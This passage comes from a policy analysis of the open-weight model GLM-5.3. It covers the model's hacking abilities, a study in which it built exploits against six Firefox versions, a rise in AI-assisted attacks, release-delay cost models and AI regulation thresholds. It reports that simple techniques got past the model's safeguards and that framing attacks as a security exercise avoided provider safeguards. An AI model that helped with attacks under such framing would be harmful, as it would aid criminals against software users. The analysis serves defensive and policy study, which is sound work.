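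GLM-5.3's safeguards weren't much of an obstacle either. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Being able to bypass the safeguards matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company. Irregular didn't need such techniques, because the model refused none of its 13 attacks.

### Six versions of Firefox

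The strongest evidence comes from Epoch AI's study of Firefox. Mozilla, the browser's developer, makes its security fixes public before users receive the update. It describes the fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could recognise such fixes and use them to attack people who were still waiting for the update. Mozilla published most, if not all, of the relevant fixes after Z.ai had finished training the model, so the model's memory of its training data can explain much less of the result.

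Firefox has about 200 million users, and GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. For each one, it built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page, even if they didn't click on anything. A criminal could have used the same method to take visitors' saved passwords.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, intervened at any point, even though the researchers behaved just like attackers except that they described the task as a security exercise.

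The $1,000 figure makes the attack look a little easier than it was. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. Criminals could skip some of the research but would probably have to pay for their own failed attempts. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none of them worked.

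The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Lambert adds that an attacker still has to get people to visit the page, so the exploit is only one part of a crime.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but that may not be fast enough. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one weekly update, users don't get it until the next one, seven days later. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could then use it for five days against people who update immediately, and for longer against everyone else. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until the update is ready, which would remove those five days.

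### What attackers and defenders did

Attackers were using open AI tools before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In the week of the August 14 announcement, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Alarm grew in October, which people began to call "Black October" after a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and develop code. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. It may also mean that the system had little capacity left. On October 29, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. This is weak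 evidence of a change, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

A disclosure is also different from an attack. Someone has found a flaw and announced it, often with a repair, so a rise in disclosures can be a sign that defenders are busy. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and Z.ai said in August that its models had found over 2,400. But the Firefox study shows that a published repair can help attackers until people install it, so organisations that update slowly might be less safe for a while.

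Figures from Japan come closer to measuring actual harm. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the total doesn't show how many.

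On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

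The latest and most worrying report, Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), describes a December 5 warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Targeting a power company is much easier than cutting off its customers' power, so a count of attempts would not show how much damage the campaigns had done.

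### How much of this was due to GLM-5.3

The attacks increased after Z.ai published the weights, but this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the increase. Everyone could download the model on the same day, so there is no control group of countries or companies whose attackers didn't have it.

Attackers also had other models. The British finding mentions resold access, and a criminal using someone else's account on a closed model may get better help than GLM-5.3 can give. Other open-weight models were available too, GLM-5.2 from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro from November 4. Based on early figures, Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. The British centre's "cheap open models" could be any of these open-weight models.

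There is some evidence that criminals run open-weight models themselves. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers installing them on hijacked cloud computers. Hijacking such computers would get round one of the main obstacles to using GLM-5.3, its need for at least 217 GB of memory, which is far more than an ordinary computer has.

The timing is suggestive but hard to interpret. In the invented hospital example, a gang with a ready-made model still needed nine weeks to get computing power and prepare the rest of the crime. A gang like that which started on August 28 would have been ready on October 30. Attacks in September must have come from faster groups or from groups that had started preparing with other tools. Lambert's observation in early October that little had changed was weak evidence of safety, because many attackers might not have been ready yet.

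Reporting probably changed as well. After the October headlines, more companies would have checked their systems for intruders, and investigators would have been quicker to suspect AI. One break-in at a software supplier can also lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports. These effects could explain a lot of the Japanese increase. They explain the British finding less convincingly, because it concerns how attackers worked as well as how many attacks there were.

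Even if investigators knew which model each attacker had used, they would still need to know what the attacker would have done without it. Suppose there were 1,000 more break-ins in the autumn than in the spring, and attackers used GLM-5.3 in 200 of them. If three quarters of those attackers would have succeeded anyway with GLM-5.2 or a resold account, the release caused 50 break-ins. If only a quarter would have succeeded, it caused 150. No published figures show which share is closer to the truth.

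It is reasonable to think open-weight models contributed to the rise, since the British centre names them, but nobody can say how much GLM-5.3 added to it.

### Which predictions have done better

Predictions of a moderate but serious rise in attacks have been the most accurate so far. Chmura expected more exploitation of unpatched flaws, and the British centre described attacks, most of which ordinary good practice would have stopped. Lambert's forecast of an acceleration also fits the evidence well.

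The claim that little had changed held for only a few weeks, until the wave of disclosures. On October 30, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which would be expensive and require hard work from the whole software industry. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had talked reasonably about a new era of instability.

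The predictions of disaster have not come true. Reports of strained specialists and thousands of breaches describe real harm, but there had been no widespread collapse of public services by December 5. Mowshowitz's warning of "chaos" is harder to judge. Lambert considered it one of the more reasonable warnings and thought that, by the end of October, the chaos had affected only organisations running large digital products, though this might change.

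The autumn's events give Lambert's side only limited support, because the claim about Mythos concerned an accidental release in April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. If the autumn was milder than some people feared, part of the reason may be that attackers did not get such a model in April. The events are a better test of what happens when open-weight developers catch up after a few months than of what would have happened without a delay.

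Ninety-nine days is also a short time. Some attackers will need longer to learn how to use the model, and others may combine it with better tools or train it further. The FBI's warning suggests that campaigns against infrastructure were still under way. A long power cut that investigators traced to an open-weight model would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists' case than another month of breach reports.

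Neither prediction was precise enough to clearly settle the argument. Wiblin did not say how much damage would count as a disaster, and Lambert admitted that "fine" needed a clearer definition. A better forecast would give a probability that, for example, AI-assisted attacks will shut down emergency care at ten or more hospitals for at least two days within a year of a release. People could disagree about the probability and later check whether the attacks had this effect.

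### Data that could settle the argument

Investigators could start by recording which model an attacker used, how the attacker got access to it and when the break-in began. The start date matters because companies may not discover and report an attack until months later. With these records from a few hundred incidents in several countries, researchers could see whether attacks rose suddenly after August 28 or had been increasing steadily since the spring.

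They could also construct a partial control group from software flaws. GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws and not others, so if its release made a difference, attackers should have started exploiting more of the flaws that it can handle. Easy flaws always attract more attackers, so researchers would have to compare each group of flaws with similar ones from before the release. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

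| Flaws | Exploited within a month, before August 28 | Exploited within a month, after August 28 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 can exploit them | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| GLM-5.3 can't exploit them | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

A general increase in crime, or better reporting, would affect both groups. Subtracting the 2 points leaves a rise of 18 points that these factors probably don't explain. Closed models can exploit many of the same flaws, so the 18 points would measure the effect of all models with this ability becoming easier to get. To find GLM-5.3's share, researchers would still need the records of which model attackers used.

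A proposal for defenders from Japan's AI Safety Institute could provide part of this work. The institute wants companies to consider which flaws a model has been able to exploit when they decide what to repair first. It has not yet tested whether this improves their decisions. If the institute kept an up-to-date list of these flaws, researchers could compare it with what attackers did.

The harm done by the attacks would be better evidence about the predictions than their number. A thousand break-ins that each took a company a day to repair would be bad, but they are what Lambert meant by muddling through, while ten that closed hospitals would be closer to what Wiblin feared. It would be especially useful to know how many victims had already installed every available update. If almost none had, the British centre's advice about good practice should work against most such attacks. If many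 had, defenders would need more than good practice, and the case for delaying the next model of this kind would be much stronger.

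## How release rules can account for spread over time

How long a developer should delay releasing a dangerous model depends on how soon people would get the same capability without it, and on what defenders can repair in the meantime. A rule based only on whether the model is dangerous doesn't account for either factor.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of AI capabilities by the falling cost of training. In their model, a developer's money buys a number of computing operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance:

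performance = f_a(f_h(investment)).

Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, or roughly 160-fold in four years. The cost of training one image classifier fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

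As the cost of training falls, more developers can afford any fixed level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). If the cost keeps falling 3.6-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $28 million in one year and $8 million in two.

| Developer's budget | Years until it can train the capability |
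| --- | --- |
| $100 million | 0 |
| $10 million | 1.8 |
| $1 million | 3.6 |
| $10,000 | 7.2 |

By the time the $1 million developer can match what the leader first built for $100 million, the leader can do 100 times as much with its $100 million as it could at the start. Leaders have also raised their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train, which would be over 20 times the cost of GPT-3.

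The table assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. If any developer in the table publishes its model's weights, everyone listed below that developer gets the capability that day. The counterfactual date therefore depends on when the first developer willing to publish its weights can afford the training, and hardly at all on a criminal gang's own budget.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". They want governments to use this period to learn from the leading developers which dangers to expect, and to control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. The leading developers can also use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

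This defence is weaker for tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Trailing models catch up on these tasks, and the leaders' only remaining advantage is that they can run more copies. Some capabilities also favour the attacker however capable the models are. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model, and they think governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

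The critical period can also be shorter than it looks, because a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until long after training.

### The falling cost of running a model

Someone who downloads a model pays only to run it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

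If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the $1,000 attack on Firefox would cost about $77 a year later. Many gangs can already afford $1,000, but the lower price would let them attack far more targets.

But the fall may be much smaller for tasks as long as hacking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that AI prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year, but that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than the price per token was falling. Roodman and Bye's method fits an attacker's situation better in one respect, because it holds the required performance fixed. But their tests are exam questions and games, while the Firefox attacks took at least 12 hours each, so the 13-fold figure is probably near the upper end for hacking.

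Much of the 13-fold yearly fall in running costs comes from people switching to newer models, and Zhu found that the listed price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. A developer estimating the harm from its own release should therefore not count the extra harm that cheaper successors will do.

### What a delay is worth

The harm that a release adds is roughly the extra harm per month times the months until the counterfactual date, less the benefit to defenders. Repairs can end the harm sooner. With a delay of d months, this becomes

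added harm = h × E − b × (M − d).

Here h is the extra harm that attackers do each month with the weights, and b is what defenders gain each month from having them. M is the number of months from now to the counterfactual date. E is the number of months after release in which attackers can do the harm, up to the counterfactual date or the end of repairs, whichever comes first.

Suppose a new model would let attackers cost a region's hospitals an extra $2 million a month, while defenders would gain $300,000 a month from having the weights. A rival will publish an equally capable model in eight months. Defenders learn of the danger today and start repairs immediately, whatever the developer decides.

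Two repair times are realistic, two weeks and around four and a half months. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If the flaw is in a website that the company runs itself, the patch ends the danger, but customers have to install most patches themselves. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publicising a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A patch that takes nearly 90 days, followed by 45 days for installation, can therefore take around four and a half months in total.

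| Time until repairs are complete | Publish now | Wait two weeks | Wait six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | $1.4 million net benefit | $2.25 million net benefit | $0.6 million net benefit |
| Four and a half months | $6.6 million net harm | $5.75 million net harm | $0.6 million net benefit |
| Never | $13.6 million net harm | $12.75 million net harm | $3.4 million net harm |

When repairs take two weeks, a two-week delay prevents all the harm. A six-month delay prevents no more harm and leaves defenders without the weights for longer. When repairs take four and a half months, a two-week delay achieves very little, because attackers still have four months to break in. A six-month delay prevents all the harm, though publishing as soon as the repairs were complete would be slightly better.

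With these figures, publishing immediately does more good than harm only if repairs take less than b × M ÷ h, or 1.2 months. If the rival were going to publish in one month, a two-week delay would halve the net harm in the slow case, from $1.7 million to $0.85 million. A six-month delay would achieve no more than a one-month delay.

Developers can easily misjudge the counterfactual date. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 87 days later, and it was about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, but one company's release is enough to set the counterfactual date.

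### What the calculation leaves out

The rate of harm from a released model changes over time. Attackers need time to get computing power and prepare, so the first weeks after a release may be quiet. If every attacker needed nine weeks, defenders who finished preparing in eight would be safe even if the release weren't delayed. Harm may grow later as people train the model further and share better tools.

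The danger falls as defenders repair flaws, but it may never reach zero, because a model that can exploit this month's flaws can probably exploit some of next month's. The calculation also assumes that defenders start work at once, and they may not.

An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a release added a 0.1% chance each month of a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, h would be $1 billion a month. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, and a tenfold error would change the decision, so the calculation is better suited to hacking risks than to biological ones.

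It also treats the rival's date as fixed. A rival might publish sooner to win customers from a developer that waits, or might wait too if developers shared a norm of waiting. It leaves out the benefits to researchers and ordinary businesses as well. Adding them would raise b and favour earlier release, but those benefits may not go to the people whose hospital has to close.

### Project Glasswing's head start

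Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use the critical period. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, which used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software.

Organisations that could repair their own code got good results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July.

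Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

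The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws.

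*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents 217 fixes as the project's total, but the true total must be higher, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox. The record seems to cover Anthropic's scans of open-source software and leave out fixes partners made to their own software. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes on the record. Attackers had exploited only two of them, but the count can't show whether the repairs came in time or most of the flaws were of little use to criminals.

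The length of the head start mattered too. The first partners had 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If a repair took the full 90 days and customers needed another 45 to install it, partners had to find the flaw in the first eight days for the repair to be installed before publication. About 150 more organisations, including some in healthcare, power and water, joined in June and had at most 87 days. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need access to such tools.

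So Glasswing probably made large, well-staffed software companies safer before models like GLM-5.3 arrived, but did much less for volunteer-run projects and organisations that install patches slowly. More money for people who check and write patches would have made the same 143 days more useful. Mythos Preview can also write patches, but The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

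Shorter deadlines may speed up some of this work. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Google's flaw-hunting team will cut its deadline to 30 days in 2028. If software companies kept up, a shorter delay before publishing a model would be enough, but otherwise attackers would learn about more unrepaired flaws.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. In between, it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It disclosed that its models had found over 1,000 critical or high-severity flaws, some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

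Maintainers also took two weeks on average to patch a serious Glasswing flaw. A maintainer who heard about a flaw on August 14 would typically have finished the patch on the day the weights came out, before most customers had installed it. The delay could protect an online service whose operator patches it directly, but not a customer such as a hospital, which would still have to install the patch. Work on the model's own safeguards achieved even less, because Z.ai could not control how people changed or used the model after release, as it acknowledged.

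A longer delay would have helped only until another open-weight model was as good at such attacks. The next one that might have been, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on November 4. If it was as good, Z.ai could have given defenders up to 82 days from its announcement instead of the 14 it gave them. That would still have been too short for the slowest repairs, but long enough for many others.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the delay was still too short to address his concern. The delay did show that a Chinese open-weight developer will hold back a finished model for safety reasons, and the next delay could be longer.

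### Access for vetted users

Vetted access reduces the benefits defenders lose during a delay, because they can use a model before its weights are public. In the invented example, defenders lose $1.8 million in benefits over six months without the weights. If vetted access gave them two thirds of those benefits, the loss would fall to $600,000.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Defense Access is for work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organisations that test safety systems.

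The levels differ a lot. On a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. With Red Team Access, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. A team that needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable might therefore find Defense Access inadequate. Red Team Access is as useful as the unrestricted model, including to a criminal who gets through the vetting.

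An open-weight developer can offer similar access before release, as Z.ai did, and can keep its hosted version available to vetted users afterwards. But once the weights are public, vetting no longer restricts anyone, so its value depends on how many defenders the developer admits before release. It may be easier to reach small hospitals through their software suppliers than to vet each one.

### Waiting for a milestone instead of a date

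A developer could tie a release to what defenders have done instead of choosing a date in advance. For a model that is good at hacking, the condition might be that 90% of hospitals have installed patches for the flaws it can exploit. For one that is good at biology, the condition might be that all the main DNA suppliers screen their orders. Z.ai and Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* moves in this direction by making society's resilience one of four factors in setting risk thresholds, along with the model's capabilities, who might misuse it and where people will use it.

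The developer needs to choose the target carefully, because the last few repairs can take as long as all the others. Suppose that each week a tenth of the hospitals still at risk install the patch. After two weeks, only 19% have installed it. Reaching 90% takes 22 weeks, and reaching 99% takes 44. If a rival will publish in 35 weeks, waiting for 90% makes sense, but 99% would come nine weeks too late.

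A developer also can't make hospitals install patches. If nobody has the job of meeting the milestone, a temporary delay becomes permanent, which some people would welcome and others would see as a broken promise. A latest release date would prevent this, but it would be reckless to publish a model that could help cause a pandemic just because the date had arrived.

Somebody also has to measure progress toward the milestone. Researchers can scan the internet for servers that run outdated software, but they can't see most of the machines inside a hospital. An independent body with access to hospitals' records could measure progress better than the developer, which has a commercial reason to conclude that the milestone has been met.

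### Testing published models again

Further training and better software can make old test results out of date. Evaluators could therefore retest the most downloaded models every six months, or sooner if someone finds a new training method or publishes a much stronger modified version.

Retesting a released model can show defenders which flaws to repair first, even though the weights can't be recalled. Hosting sites could also stop distributing a dangerous version, and the developer could correct its allowance for later gains before it publishes its next model. If outsiders raised the last model's score by 15 points when the developer had allowed for six, the developer should allow for more than six next time.

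Retesting would be most useful with an agreement on who acts on the results. Without one, an evaluator who found that a popular model had crossed a threshold might have nobody to tell except the public, including attackers. A sensible procedure would be for evaluators to tell software companies first and publish the finding after the companies have had time to respond, as security researchers do with software flaws.

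### Europe's threshold

A law can require tests or delays only for the models it covers, and most laws on advanced AI define those models by the amount of computing used to train them.

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The underlying legal test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold uses the amount of training computation to estimate how capable a model is relative to others.

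This suits trailing models badly. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If Z.ai trained the base on 27 trillion tokens, as it did for the earlier GLM-5, the total was

6 × 40 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about two thirds of the European threshold. Post-training could have brought the total above the line, but only if it added more than half as much computing again. One of the most capable open-weight models at hacking may therefore escape the presumption.

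Open-source models below the threshold are exempt from most of the Act's documentation duties, though their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It could do this for a dangerous model behind the frontier, but the developer could object that its model does not match the most advanced ones.

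The Act is also weak on open weights. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that comes too late for weights people have already downloaded. To be useful, enforcement must happen before release.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but its threshold is ten times Europe's and about fifteen times the estimated training compute of GLM-5.3's base model. The law relies on disclosure and incident reports, and doesn't let the state stop a release.

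Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models that developers had trained on the outputs of a larger frontier model, so it could have reached a trailing model that took relatively little computing to train.

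Fixed computing thresholds also become less effective over time. If language models improved as quickly as the image classifiers that Pilz and colleagues describe, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁵ two and a half years later. The later model would be just as dangerous, but neither state law would cover it. Specialised models can need far less computation to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, and they worry that similar tools could help with biological weapons.

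### Washington's rules

The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that the framework did not cover open-weight models as of summer 2026. In effect, it selects models by how their capabilities rank and how developers release them, so it misses open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

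Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals that would set up government evaluations and allow a regulator to block dangerous models. These proposals come closer to measuring capability than a threshold based on operations does. Whether they cover trailing models will depend on which models the regulator has to evaluate, since an untested dangerous model would go unnoticed.

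American export controls have mostly not applied to published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a Biden administration rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. The rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

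The June 2026 order against Anthropic named two models and set no general threshold. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. A government can use such an order to act quickly when a company controls access to a model, but the order would achieve little if the weights were already on thousands of computers.

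Some officials have also suggested restricting Chinese open models, in response to claims that their developers copied American ones. That would restrict models by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be easy to evade, and instead favors deciding how to release each model based on its own risks.

| Rule | What the trigger measures | What it can miss |
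| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Computing, as a stand-in for rank | Efficiently trained models that are dangerous but not among the most advanced |
| California's SB 53 | Computing, with extra duties based on revenue | Most trailing models, and smaller companies' safety plans |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's |
| White House voluntary framework | Rank, among closed models | Open-weight models |
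| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Computing | Capable models trained with less |
| The three newer bills | Capability, for models the regulator evaluates | Dangerous models it doesn't evaluate |
| Export rule of January 2025 | Computing and rank, among closed models | Published weights |
| Export order of June 2026 | Nothing general, as it named two models | Every other model |

### A trigger based on capability

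A rule aimed at models behind the frontier would be based on what a model can do. Developers could run a cheap screening test on any general-purpose model before publishing its weights, and run expensive tests only if the score came near a level that had already caused concern. The rule could still use training compute to exempt very small models, provided that specialised biology models had their own test. The regulator would need to update the tests as developers learned to train for them, and to lower the score that triggers further testing when new methods made released models easier to improve.

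Such a rule would also have to bind the developers concerned, many of which are in China. The EU can regulate Chinese models offered in Europe, but people there can still easily download model files published elsewhere. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A Chinese rule requiring capability tests before release would cover more of the leading open-weight models than any US federal or California rule.
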